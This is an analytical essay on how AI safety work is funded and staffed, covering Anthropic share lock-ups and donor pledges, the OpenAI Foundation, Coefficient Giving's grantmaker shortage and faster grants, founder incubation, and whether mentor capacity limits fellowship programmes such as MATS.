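Most of the owners cannot sell yet. Before a company goes public, insiders usually agree not to sell their shares for a set period, called a lock-up. Mint reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that they must schedule each sale in advance, many of them by at least 60 days. Pollard adds that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the lock-up ends in stages set out in the prospectus. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes no later than 180 days after the prospectus, or about mid-May 2027. The co-founders must wait longest, as they cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls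 up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

AI safety will also compete with other causes for this money. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings influenced many of these donors, told Pollard that the money was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. GiveDirectly has spent months preparing to expand its cash transfers and has raised investment to supply recipients with many more mobile phones. The head of a charity for wild animals has met Anthropic employees. At least one co-founder was about to donate to Trump Accounts, an American savings programme for children. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety and to groups linked to effective altruism, but those groups include charities for global health and animals.

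A small share of this money could still greatly increase funding for AI safety. Suppose the co-founders and staff give away 5% of the $179 billion in pledged shares and company match each year, and a tenth of that goes to AI safety. The field would get about $900 million a year, almost as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. If only a hundredth went to AI safety, the field would get about $90 million a year, less than Macroscopic Ventures alone plans to give. Nobody yet knows which share is closer to what AI safety will receive.

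Forecasts of total new giving from AI wealth are no more specific. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers every cause and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Coefficient Giving said in its own announcement that it was unclear how much new money would arrive, or when.

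### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a similar gap between its wealth and its spending on safety. It owns about 26% of the company. Olson values this stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion earlier in 2026, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion.

In October 2025 the foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money. It planned to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, and AI resilience may receive about $250 million of that, or 1% of the $25 billion. AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so research on alignment and control will get less than $250 million.

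### Advocacy, unpopular views and the second funder

American tax law causes one of the remaining gaps. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it can fund a study of how to regulate AI, but it cannot pay for political campaigns and can do very little to support lobbying. The Public Benefit Fund is not a private foundation, but Anthropic has said it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving either.

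Anthropic's matching scheme also discourages staff from funding political work. When an early employee donates $1 million of shares to a charity, the company adds three shares for each one, so $4 million goes to charity. If the scheme covers only charities, as Protos describes it, a lobbying group would get at most $1 million from the same shares, less any tax on the sale. Lobbying would then have to do more than four times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

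Some money is available for political work. Anthropic has given to Public First Action, an advocacy group. In a post about the donation, Anthropic describes it as a way to draw attention to AI policy and calls for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. A group that wants to slow Anthropic down probably cannot count on similar support. People who advise individual donors argue that those donors should now move their money from safety research to lobbying. These advisers would gain clients if donors agreed, but large foundations do face legal limits on funding lobbying.

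Other groups lack money because the main funder disagrees with them or worries about its own reputation. When Good Ventures narrowed its giving in 2024, it stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks and many think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear under American influence. Each decision may have been right, but when one funder supplies most of the money, it is hard for others to correct its mistakes.

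Donors from Anthropic may not fund the work that existing funders leave out, because many of them share those funders' outlook. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) says it is unlikely that much of their money will reach the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone does not show this, since a funder might also refuse because it thought public campaigning was ineffective. Transformer has a stake in the question because Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

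A conflict of interest also arises when donors own shares in the company under study. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers and requires them to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest version of the policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do such reviews. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donors who own them. Karnofsky has also argued for safety measures that do not slow companies down. Employees can sincerely agree, but the value of their shares may depend on the company not slowing down.

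Even well-funded groups may need a second funder. In early 2025 Benjamin Todd wrote that many organisations in the field received about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures. If such a group spends $10 million a year, other donors provide $2 million and would have to give five times as much to replace Good Ventures. An outside donation makes the group less dependent on Good Ventures, even if Good Ventures reduces its own grant by the same amount, so that the group can do no more research than before. Reduced dependence matters to an experienced person deciding whether to leave a secure job to work there.

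### What an outside dollar is worth

Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal dollar for AI safety. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grant does one unit of good per dollar, and a lobbying group that Good Ventures cannot fund would do three. An outside donor who funds the group gets three units per dollar. If the donor instead funds a project that Good Ventures would have funded, Good Ventures can spend the money it saves on another marginal grant, so the donor in effect gets one unit per dollar, however good the project is.

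The estimate applies to opportunities specialists picked out, so a donor who chooses without their help should not expect the same result. It also rests on grantmakers' judgement, and Coefficient Giving, which made the estimate, now advises outside donors and wants more of them. The estimate was made before the flotation, and the ratio may have moved in either direction since. If Good Ventures has lowered its bar to spend more, the gaps are now relatively more valuable. But if Anthropic's staff start to fill them, an outside dollar will eventually be worth no more than one from Good Ventures.

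There may also be a temporary funding gap while the new donors wait to sell their shares. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, argued that if his favoured charities were going to receive a lot of money the following year, his own donations would do more good before it arrived. Because of the lock-ups, this argument also applies in 2027 to work that cannot wait. It is weaker for projects supported by Coefficient Giving, which is already spending faster in anticipation of the same money.

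### Wealth tied to AI share prices

Most of this wealth depends on how well the AI industry does. The OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI, and Anthropic's donors own shares in Anthropic. Moskovitz's fortune came from Meta, which also develops AI. He and Cari Tuna also invested early in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

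Anthropic's shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price, then fell by as much as 10% before the market opened the next morning, according to Gulf News. A 10% fall takes about $13 billion off the value of the co-founders' pledge, many times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Taiwan's main share index fell by up to 6.4% on the same day as the fall in Anthropic's shares, as investors sold AI-related stocks. Anthropic would also still have heavy obligations if demand fell. It has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and it cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts.

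Even if the shares lost 80% of their offer price, the co-founders' pledge would still be worth about $23 billion. The greater danger is to organisations that grow now because they expect the money later. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding partly to prepare the field for new donors. Transformer's comparison of the co-founders' pledge with Moskovitz's wealth in March 2026 implies that he was worth about $10 billion, excluding money he had already given away. A fortune of that size cannot support $1 billion a year for AI safety, along with several other causes, for very long. If the new donors don't appear, some groups that expanded in 2026 could lose much of their funding just when their payrolls are largest.

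Kaufman points out that recipients would not have to return donations after a crash, because Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately. In that respect, the recipients would still be better off than FTX's grantees.

A crash would probably also make safety researchers easier to hire, because AI companies would cut jobs or pay, but nonprofits would have less money to hire them. In a boom, donors are rich, but AI companies also pay the most for the same researchers. A donor could get more research for each dollar by selling shares in the boom and spending the cash in the slump. But the lock-ups prevent most Anthropic shareholders from selling before 2027, and donors who expect AI to transform the world within a few years may not want to wait for a slump.

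## Whether grantmakers and founders are the bottleneck

A research group usually has to persuade a grantmaker before it can use a donor's money. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving for another funder, the Astralis Foundation, estimated that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, measured in full-time jobs. He called this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes, and said that counting programme leaders, advisers and people in similar roles would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 grantmakers direct $1 billion in a year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million.

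The number of grantmakers has grown more slowly than funding. Hazell estimated from a quick look at old staff lists that Coefficient Giving had 2 to 2.5 times as many programme staff at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2022, or growth of 26 to 36% a year. Its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building more than doubled in 2025 alone. This gap does not prove a shortage of grantmakers, because the same staff could make larger grants.

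### How a grant is made

Passive grantmaking starts when a proposal arrives, often in reply to a request for proposals, a public notice of the work a funder wants to support. Kim (2026) explains in *What's wrong with grantmaking?* that the grantmaker then has to judge both the project and the applicant. Judging the project means asking whether it matters, how it is most likely to fail and whether it could do harm. The grantmaker has to infer the applicant's competence from past work and references.

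The grantmaker can also change the proposal. Hazell describes asking applicants to expand one part of a budget and cut another, suggesting a hire they had not considered, or making the second half of the money conditional on milestones. The grantmaker then writes a recommendation for someone more senior to approve. A grant that seems obvious to a specialist may not seem so to a chief executive with many other duties, so the specialist has to argue for it.

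Active grantmaking starts before anyone applies. The grantmaker decides what the field lacks, outlines a project to supply it, and looks for someone to run it. That person may have to leave a good job. Kim points out that a grantmaker may talk someone into applying and then realise, while evaluating the application, that the person is not suitable.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who commented on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* said that some grant renewals are quick, but that others take longer because staff advise the organisation on its plans or help it make an important hire.

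Some of these steps take time but no rare skill. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025), Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on the foundation's technical safety team, says that on large grants he often leaves questions such as the health of an organisation's board to a generalist colleague. That frees him to judge which research is promising, something fewer of his colleagues can do. The other scarce skill is judging whether a particular person will succeed. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* calls every grant "an expensive decision made with too little information".

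### A team that tripled

The main evidence that more grantmakers would lead to more good research comes from Mendel's team, which made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make over $140 million in 2025. Over the same period, the team grew from about one grant investigator to three, so the annual amount per investigator went from about $40 million to about $47 million. Mendel reported that the team thought the distribution of impact per dollar had stayed about the same, with about three times as much excellent work to fund and three times as much borderline work.

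If that is right, the team was far from running out of good projects in 2024. Suppose its first $40 million did three units of good per dollar, and the next $100 million would have gone to weaker projects that did only one. The average would have fallen to about 1.6. It could stay at three only if the extra $100 million did as much good per dollar as the first $40 million. Good Ventures could have paid for such projects in 2024, which suggests that the projects lacked a grantmaker.

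On Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

Many of the good technical projects may not have existed until a grantmaker asked for them. Peter Favaloro, who set up the enlarged technical team, wrote before it grew that a lack of grantmakers had limited its giving. He also wrote that when the foundation looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. Mendel says he spends most of his time bringing in better proposals. The researcher Jason Gross once asked him for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try something much larger, and they went on to found Theorem, a company that works on mathematically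 proving software correct. They told him they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant.

A colleague's comment on Mendel's post suggests why impact per dollar might not fall as a grantmaking team grows. Mendel knew more than the rest of the team about theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and the colleague thought the team would have made fewer and worse grants in both areas without him. A new specialist can start with the best projects in a neglected area, whereas a second person with the same knowledge would have to choose from the weaker projects left in areas the team already covers.

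However, the claim that impact per dollar held steady is weak evidence. Mendel made it in a recruitment post without giving ratings or a method, and the people judging the grants had also chosen them. Most grants from 2025 could not have produced much by the end of that year, so the team was largely repeating the forecasts that had led it to make them. In 2028, outsiders could provide stronger evidence by rating grants from both years without knowing which year each came from.

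The extra staff may also have caused only part of the growth. A foundation that decides to spend more will usually hire people and relax its limits at the same time. In 2025 the team also invited proposals through Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which was open to anyone, and an open call can bring in projects that no grantmaker had to find. The staff were still responsible for part of the call's effect, since Mendel helped write it, and his colleague thought the sections he worked on attracted better applications.

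One commenter on the post doubted that the number of grantmakers was the main problem. After three calls with the foundation, the commenter concluded that most of its grantmakers did not understand the hardest parts of alignment, and that hiring one person who did might roughly double the amount of really well-directed money. The commenter sent the foundation about ten names. Many of them did not want to give up research but would have been willing to distribute grants alongside it.

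### The argument of May 2026

Luke Muehlhauser, who runs another of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, made a stronger claim in May 2026. He wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. That would pay dozens or hundreds of people to work full-time.

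If nobody took the job, the foundation would usually grant the money a year later, so the value of the hire depends on how much good that delay loses. Suppose a dollar does 20% less good if it arrives a year late. Delaying $30 million by a year then loses as much good as $6 million would have done, which is still a lot for one vacancy. The loss is larger if the foundation is short of grantmakers every year, because late grants then hold up later ones. It is also larger if AI is about to transform the world, as Muehlhauser thinks it may be.

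The writer Scott Alexander could not reconcile this with what he saw. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, though he said he had not thought the list through. He had also worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits people to spend a month or two looking into organisations and then give millions to those that seem good and short of money. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

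Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving admires might still need money. The organisation may want other donors, whose money is scarcer. It may be able to do some good with more money, but not enough per dollar to meet the foundation's bar. It may have become able to use more money since its last grant, and the foundation cannot re-examine every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting in a queue that nobody has time to clear.

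More grantmakers would shorten the queue and identify organisations that had outgrown their last grant. They would not help groups that wanted a different donor or fell below the funding bar. Muehlhauser did not say how common each case was, so his answer does not show how much funding was held up by a shortage of grantmakers. Another commenter pointed out that almost all of Alexander's five organisations had received money from Coefficient Giving, most of them within the past year.

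Muehlhauser also answered that the Survival and Flourishing Fund responds to applications, while most of the staff time his team hoped to gain would go to strategy and active grantmaking. This changed the claim to one about a shortage mainly of people to create new projects. It could also resolve Alexander's dilemma. Many of the fund's recent grantees had already received money from Coefficient Giving, so quick decisions about them may work partly because a slower funder examined them first.

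Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that there was a shortage. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and that 50 were grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, there are fewer than three organisations per grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grants, which reduces each grantmaker's load further.

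A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong one. The grantmaker argued that the relevant number is how many people could work on AI safety if funded, because grantmakers bring new people into the field. Abramovitch answered that on some views this number includes nearly everyone alive. He added that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves.

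The reply is right that you can't tell from a count of existing workers what one more grantmaker would achieve. At $240,000 per researcher, as in the mentor example, $30 million pays for 125 people for a year. If even 2% of them would otherwise have done something else, the grantmaker has added more than two researchers to the field, compared with one by becoming a researcher. But this works only if suitable people exist and someone can supervise them. Otherwise, the grants only raise the pay of existing researchers.

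Aaron Scher, commenting in July, asked when a funder would ever say it had enough grantmakers. He compared four situations:

| | Many strong applicants | Few strong applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Little money** | Grantmakers choose who gets it, but the field may not need many of them | Grantmakers should raise money or do other work |
| **Plenty of money** | A few grantmakers can say yes to most applicants, though more could help to avoid harmful projects | More grantmakers help mainly if they can create good projects |

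Scher thought the field was in the bottom-right position. If so, the case for hiring depends on whether active grantmaking works. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with it, and Mendel's story about Theorem is one example, but Scher had not seen strong enough evidence to be confident in it. Funders choose which successes to publish, and Hazell says many of the most impressive ones are too sensitive to describe. The success rate would be more informative, and calculating it would require counting the founders who turned a grantmaker down and the projects that closed.

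### Why the jobs stay empty

Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its May hiring round because it had too few applications. In June a commenter posted what appeared to be the rejection email, which said that more than 1,500 people had applied. A job can attract many applicants and still be hard to fill, as also happens with AI safety research fellowships. The number therefore doesn't prove that the shortage was imaginary, although some commenters thought it did. Mendel's team wanted people who could succeed as researchers, but most of them would rather do research. When he received his own offer, the foundation told him he was the only candidate left.

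The foundation could fill more jobs by lowering its standards. Muehlhauser said it often ends a hiring round with too few people above its bar, and that managers' time is too scarce to spend on weaker hires. Several commenters found this hard to reconcile with millions of dollars going unspent. They have a point, because on his own figures, a weaker grantmaker who also moved $30 million a year but did half as much good with each dollar would still do as much good as $15 million of normal grants. That is worth a good deal of a manager's time.

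The main defence of high hiring standards is that a bad grantmaker can do harm. Hazell points out that an employer can review a researcher's work before sharing it, but a busy manager cannot quickly check a grantmaker's judgement. Even so, he thought Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly in the past. Mendel feared that much lower standards would do long-term damage, but conceded that the team might be making the wrong trade-off. At least some of the shortage therefore comes from the hiring standards the foundation has chosen.

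### Investigating less

Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, Buhl, asked why the foundation did not investigate each grant less. Suppose half of all proposals are good. A grantmaker could examine 20 a year carefully and accept nine of the ten good ones and one bad one, or examine 40 quickly and accept 16 of the 20 good ones and four bad ones.

| Harm done by a bad grant | Net result of 20 careful investigations | Net result of 40 quick ones |
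|---|---|---|
| None, it only wastes money | 9 | 16 |
| As much as a good grant helps | 8 | 12 |
| Three times as much as a good grant helps | 6 | 4 |

When money is plentiful, quick investigation is better unless bad grants do serious harm. AI safety grants can do harm, for example by helping someone build more dangerous systems or by discrediting the field, but harm three times as large as the benefit of a good grant would be high for a typical research project. Quick investigation is also only useful if there are unread proposals. If just 20 arrive all year, the only gain from reading faster is time to look for more.

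Some smaller funders already work quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Manifund can process grants in days and lets individual grantmakers make their own decisions. By June 2026, Hazell thought funders in general were asking for less rigorous investigations than they had a year earlier.

Coefficient Giving confirmed in September that it had shortened its grant approval process. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and the foundation has removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. It approved $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

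Coefficient Giving also made much larger grants. Its $160 million grant to Resolution, which Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported in July, was more than Mendel's whole team had expected to grant in 2025. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Counting the grant to Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, the foundation committed about $300 million in three decisions. The amount one grantmaker can move is therefore not fixed, and a funder that only wants to spend more can make larger grants to groups it already trusts.

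The Resolution grant also shows how a funder can postpone some judgements. Of the money, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, so Coefficient Giving did not have to predict either. Resolution will also pass on a small part of the money to other researchers, so it will make some funding decisions itself.

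These cases were unusually easy to decide quickly. Tsimerman has won the most famous prize in mathematics, and Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. A newcomer with a strange idea has no such record, so a grantmaker has to find out whether the person is any good. Coefficient Giving did not publish its average decision time, but Kim wrote in July that its evaluations regularly took months.

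After these changes, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as the main limit on its impact. That counts against the idea that funders could solve the problem just by investigating less. But almost every organisation feels short of staff, as Scher pointed out, and Coefficient Giving was hiring when it named staff time as the limit. The sums it committed in 2026 suggest that approving and paying out money had become a smaller obstacle. Its staff probably still lack the time to examine unknown applicants and create new projects, which take far more work per dollar than another grant to Redwood.

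*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* advises new grantmakers to concentrate on opportunities many times better than their bar. If most of the value comes from these, a funder could grant $1 billion with a small staff and still miss much of the good it could have done.

### Founders

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that began in September 2026, makes the case for new projects by comparing AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors. AI had nothing similar until recently. Muehlhauser said in May that the field needed dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised auditors, and technology to verify that parties are keeping to an agreement about AI. Coefficient Giving had not received good applications for many of them.

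MATS shows how much a new organisation can grow. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, as saying that the foundation first gave MATS $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project by some students. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff at the time. It now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year. A grantmaker who looked only at established groups would have missed it. But MATS was chosen as an example in hindsight because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often such grants work.

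Several programmes already try to produce founders. Incubators such as Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab help people start AI safety organisations, and others have grown out of research fellowships. Tailwind also uses talent scouts, pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder, and holds days when people can pitch ideas. Coefficient Giving especially hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies, and thinks many of them could do more good with their own projects.

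Muehlhauser accepts that founders are scarce, but thinks grantmakers can find more of them by searching longer. Much of his team's success came from people outside its usual contacts. If he is right, founders are scarce partly because grantmakers lack the time to look for them. Scouts and referral bounties let grantmakers pay other people to do some of the searching.

Kim proposes that funders stop expecting founders to come up with the idea as well. Someone can be good at seeing what the field needs but unable to run an organisation, or the reverse, and a normal application requires both skills. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and then helps to find someone to lead the project. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, is trying to employ people full-time to find and plan such projects. With a plan already written, the funder mainly has to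 judge whether a particular person can carry it out.

Buhl's experience from some incubator work was that founding one organisation yourself is usually more effective than getting other people to found two, because a vision is hard to pass on and anyone talented enough is often already doing something just as useful. If this is generally true, active grantmaking will produce fewer organisations than its supporters hope, and some of the best grantmakers should become founders.

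A new organisation can also take people from old ones. Resolution drew its founding team from the AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a smaller alignment research group. The founders may well achieve more together, with better pay and far more computing power, but at first the field has gained an organisation and few researchers. In the mentor example, a mentor who leaves to raise money and hire full time also takes away four supervised places until someone else takes over the mentoring. A founder from another industry doesn't take a researcher or mentor away from the field, but usually knows less about the problem.

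There is much less evidence on the supply of founders than on grantmakers. There seems to be no reliable count of how many AI safety organisations start each year or how many last, and no incubator appears to have reported a shortage of good candidates. Hazell thought that founding ambitious organisations was probably even more neglected than grantmaking, but this was an impression. Tailwind says on its page that "top talent is the bottleneck", but the page is an advertisement for talent, so this is weak evidence.

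Coefficient Giving could provide better evidence by publishing Tailwind's results. If the scouts and bounties turn up few people able to lead an organisation, even with ample money on offer, founders are scarce. If they turn up many, but most then wait months for someone to evaluate them, the field is short of grantmakers.

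## Whether mentors limit how fast the field can grow

A new organisation needs researchers as well as a founder and a grant. The usual way into AI safety research is a fellowship, in which a newcomer spends a few months on a project under a mentor. More than 20 research fellowships have started in recent years. Together they are expected to take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, though many accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

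A shortage of mentors could explain why so few people get in. It could also hold people back later, when they look for jobs that require years of supervision.

### Getting into a fellowship

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the 2,203 people who applied to its summer 2026 programme. MATS used a language model to screen out 212 who clearly fell short, then used language-model scores to cut the rest to 804 so that mentors would have a manageable number to assess. Mentors ranked 189 of these as people they might take. MATS offered places to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

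Applying takes a lot of work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on MATS alone in an earlier round, without getting an offer: four on the general form, 13 on questions from particular mentors and five on tests. But low acceptance rates exaggerate how hard it is to get in somewhere, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of five programmes has a 14% chance of getting at least one place.

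Selection on this scale also rejects able people. MATS (2026) compared applications from several earlier cohorts with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows. Scores on a programming test predicted fairly well who got in, but barely correlated with the ratings. Everything in the application together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. The comparison includes only people who got in, who tended to have high test scores, so the test may still separate strong applicants from very weak ones. Near the cut-off, though, many decisions must depend on luck.

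The number of places depends on more than the number of mentors. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or about three fellows per mentor. By summer 2026 it had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. At the earlier ratio, 100 mentors could have taken about 300 fellows. Perhaps the newer mentors had less time or shared fellows with colleagues, or MATS lacked the money or space for more people.

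*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which compares letters from about 20 organisations, uses the term "near misses" for people who would have been a good fit but for whom there was no room. The people on MATS's waiting list are a clear example. Each extra place would require a mentor's time, a stipend and housing, so near misses alone don't show which of these is scarce.

Many fellowships, however, reportedly take fewer people than they have room for. More mentors would not help a programme that already has mentors available. The underlying cause may still be mentors' lack of time, if it leads them to refuse anyone who needs much help. But because applications predict performance so poorly, the next person on the list would probably do about as well as the last one admitted. Some of these programmes could therefore grow now by filling their places.

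### Getting a job afterwards

In 2026 MATS said 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working directly on AI safety or security, and 10% had co-founded startups in the field. There are good reasons not to apply these rates to all 2,000 to 2,500 fellows.

Survey estimates of how many alumni work in the field can depend on who replies. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents were doing alignment research or similar work, but only 72 people had replied, 46% of the program's past participants. If none of the others worked in the field, the true share would have been 36%. It was probably much higher than that, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

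MATS also chooses people who would probably succeed without it. According to its 2024 study of hiring needs, picking applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training even a very fast learner from scratch. Among the 2023–24 fellows, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research that winter if they had not joined MATS.

"Working on AI safety" can also mean doing independent research, which is less secure than a job. Of 36 fellows whose research support MATS extended in 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. But a third of the 36 were doing independent research, 6% were at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found employment by December 2024.

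Results from other fellowships are less certain still. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* looked at more than 600 alumni of several programmes and also found that about 80% were still in the field, but it did not formally define AI safety work and called the result preliminary. It found that 11% of fellows went on to another fellowship, so the total for 2026 counts some people twice.

An 80% rate looks implausible for the whole group. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found safety work, one year's programmes would add 1,600 people to the field. That is more than the entire full-time AI safety workforce as estimated by Marcus Abramovitch in the argument about grantmakers. Even if the real workforce is twice his estimate, it would have to grow by more than half in a year.

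At three fellows per mentor, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows need 670 to 830 mentors. Part-time programmes and mentors who take part several times a year lower that number, but the field has clearly found hundreds of people willing to supervise someone for a few months. Supervising an employee is a much longer commitment, and employers say they cannot provide that supervision.

### What employers told MATS

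The best evidence on this comes from 23 interviews MATS conducted in late 2025 with people at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most interviewees led teams or programmes, founded organisations or hired people. John Teichman did all the interviews and wrote the report. He presented it as a synthesis of impressions, so it doesn't give the number of employers who agreed with each point. Few of the interviews were about governance, and the findings there are weaker.

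The employers said that when an organisation's senior researchers have as many juniors as they can supervise well, the organisation hires only people who need almost no supervision. It cannot risk a bad hire, so it relies on references from researchers it already trusts. As a result, promising juniors cannot get the experience they need to become senior. Some large organisations did have people who could supervise more staff, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

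In a similar study from 2024, however, MATS interviewed 31 people, partly to check the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders, and found the claim "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". MATS divided researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing line of work. Connectors come up with new lines of work. Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful, but are best at managing people and projects.

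| Employer in 2024 | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with under 10 staff | Iterators | machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |

The shortage of leaders mostly affected mid-sized organisations, and even they often needed someone good with people more than someone with deep ideas. The smallest organisations generally lacked money. Most of them had formed around one founder's ideas and had plenty to work on.

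The two studies fit the view that the field's main constraint depends on how much funding is available. In 2024, during the funding shortage, small employers said they needed money. By late 2025, the largest funder had doubled its spending, and employers talked about supervision. But the studies interviewed different sets of people and did not ask everyone a fixed list of questions, so the change could partly come from who took part.

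Both also miss any need for Connectors to start new organisations. As one commenter on the 2024 study pointed out, asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A founder with a research programme rarely wants to hire someone with a different one, but the field might still need many more such people to run their own.

The 2025 interviews suggested that AI tools were making the shortage of experience worse. Employers said that senior engineers got far more out of AI coding tools than juniors did, because they could tell when the generated code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted bad code that someone later had to rewrite. Within two to five years, employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work and more people who could choose what to work on and direct AI systems. If AI systems replace juniors, mentors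 may get more research done but train fewer successors.

### Why research judgement takes years to learn

Employers found research taste the hardest skill to obtain. MATS defines it as the ability to identify promising directions, choose a project of the right size and set priorities without constant guidance. A junior researcher with good technical skills can test whether one AI system notices when another is lying, but needs research taste to judge whether the answer would matter, which shortcut would make the result worthless, and when to give up.

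People learn to make good research choices mainly by making them and seeing how they turn out. A project can take months, and its importance may take years to become clear, so a 12-week fellowship gives a junior researcher perhaps one full attempt. The mentor has often chosen the topic, which is the most important choice, before the fellowship starts.

According to the 2024 study, Iterators can be useful while they learn, since they produce results for someone else's project as they gradually develop a sense of which experiment to run next. Connectors take longer because they improve by arguing repeatedly with experienced researchers, who have little time for it. They may produce almost nothing valuable in the meantime, so a donor who pays for a Connector's training has little evidence for years of whether it is working.

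Research taste is also hard to recognise. Employers told MATS in 2025 that three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who did well under close supervision, so some wanted longer trials. Others wanted four-week trials to test four or five times as many people, accepting that these trials would produce little research.

### How quickly mentors can multiply

To see how much these delays matter, suppose each mentor trains *k* juniors a year, a share *p* of those juniors become mentors, and a share *d* of existing mentors leave each year. The number of mentors then grows at a yearly rate of *pk* − *d*.

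In a hypothetical field where each mentor trains three juniors, and each year a tenth of juniors become mentors and a tenth of mentors leave, the number of mentors grows by 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.2, or 20% a year, and doubles in 3.8 years. If a fifth of juniors become mentors instead, it grows by 50% a year and doubles in 1.7 years.

This version assumes that someone who trains this year can supervise others next year. If juniors need three more years, this year's new mentors come from the smaller group of mentors who were teaching three years earlier, and growth is slower in every case:

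| Assumptions | Growth without delay | Doubling time | Growth with three more years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 3, *p* = 0.1, *d* = 0.1 | 20% | 3.8 years | 12% | 6.3 years |
| *p* rises to 0.2 | 50% | 1.7 years | 23% | 3.4 years |
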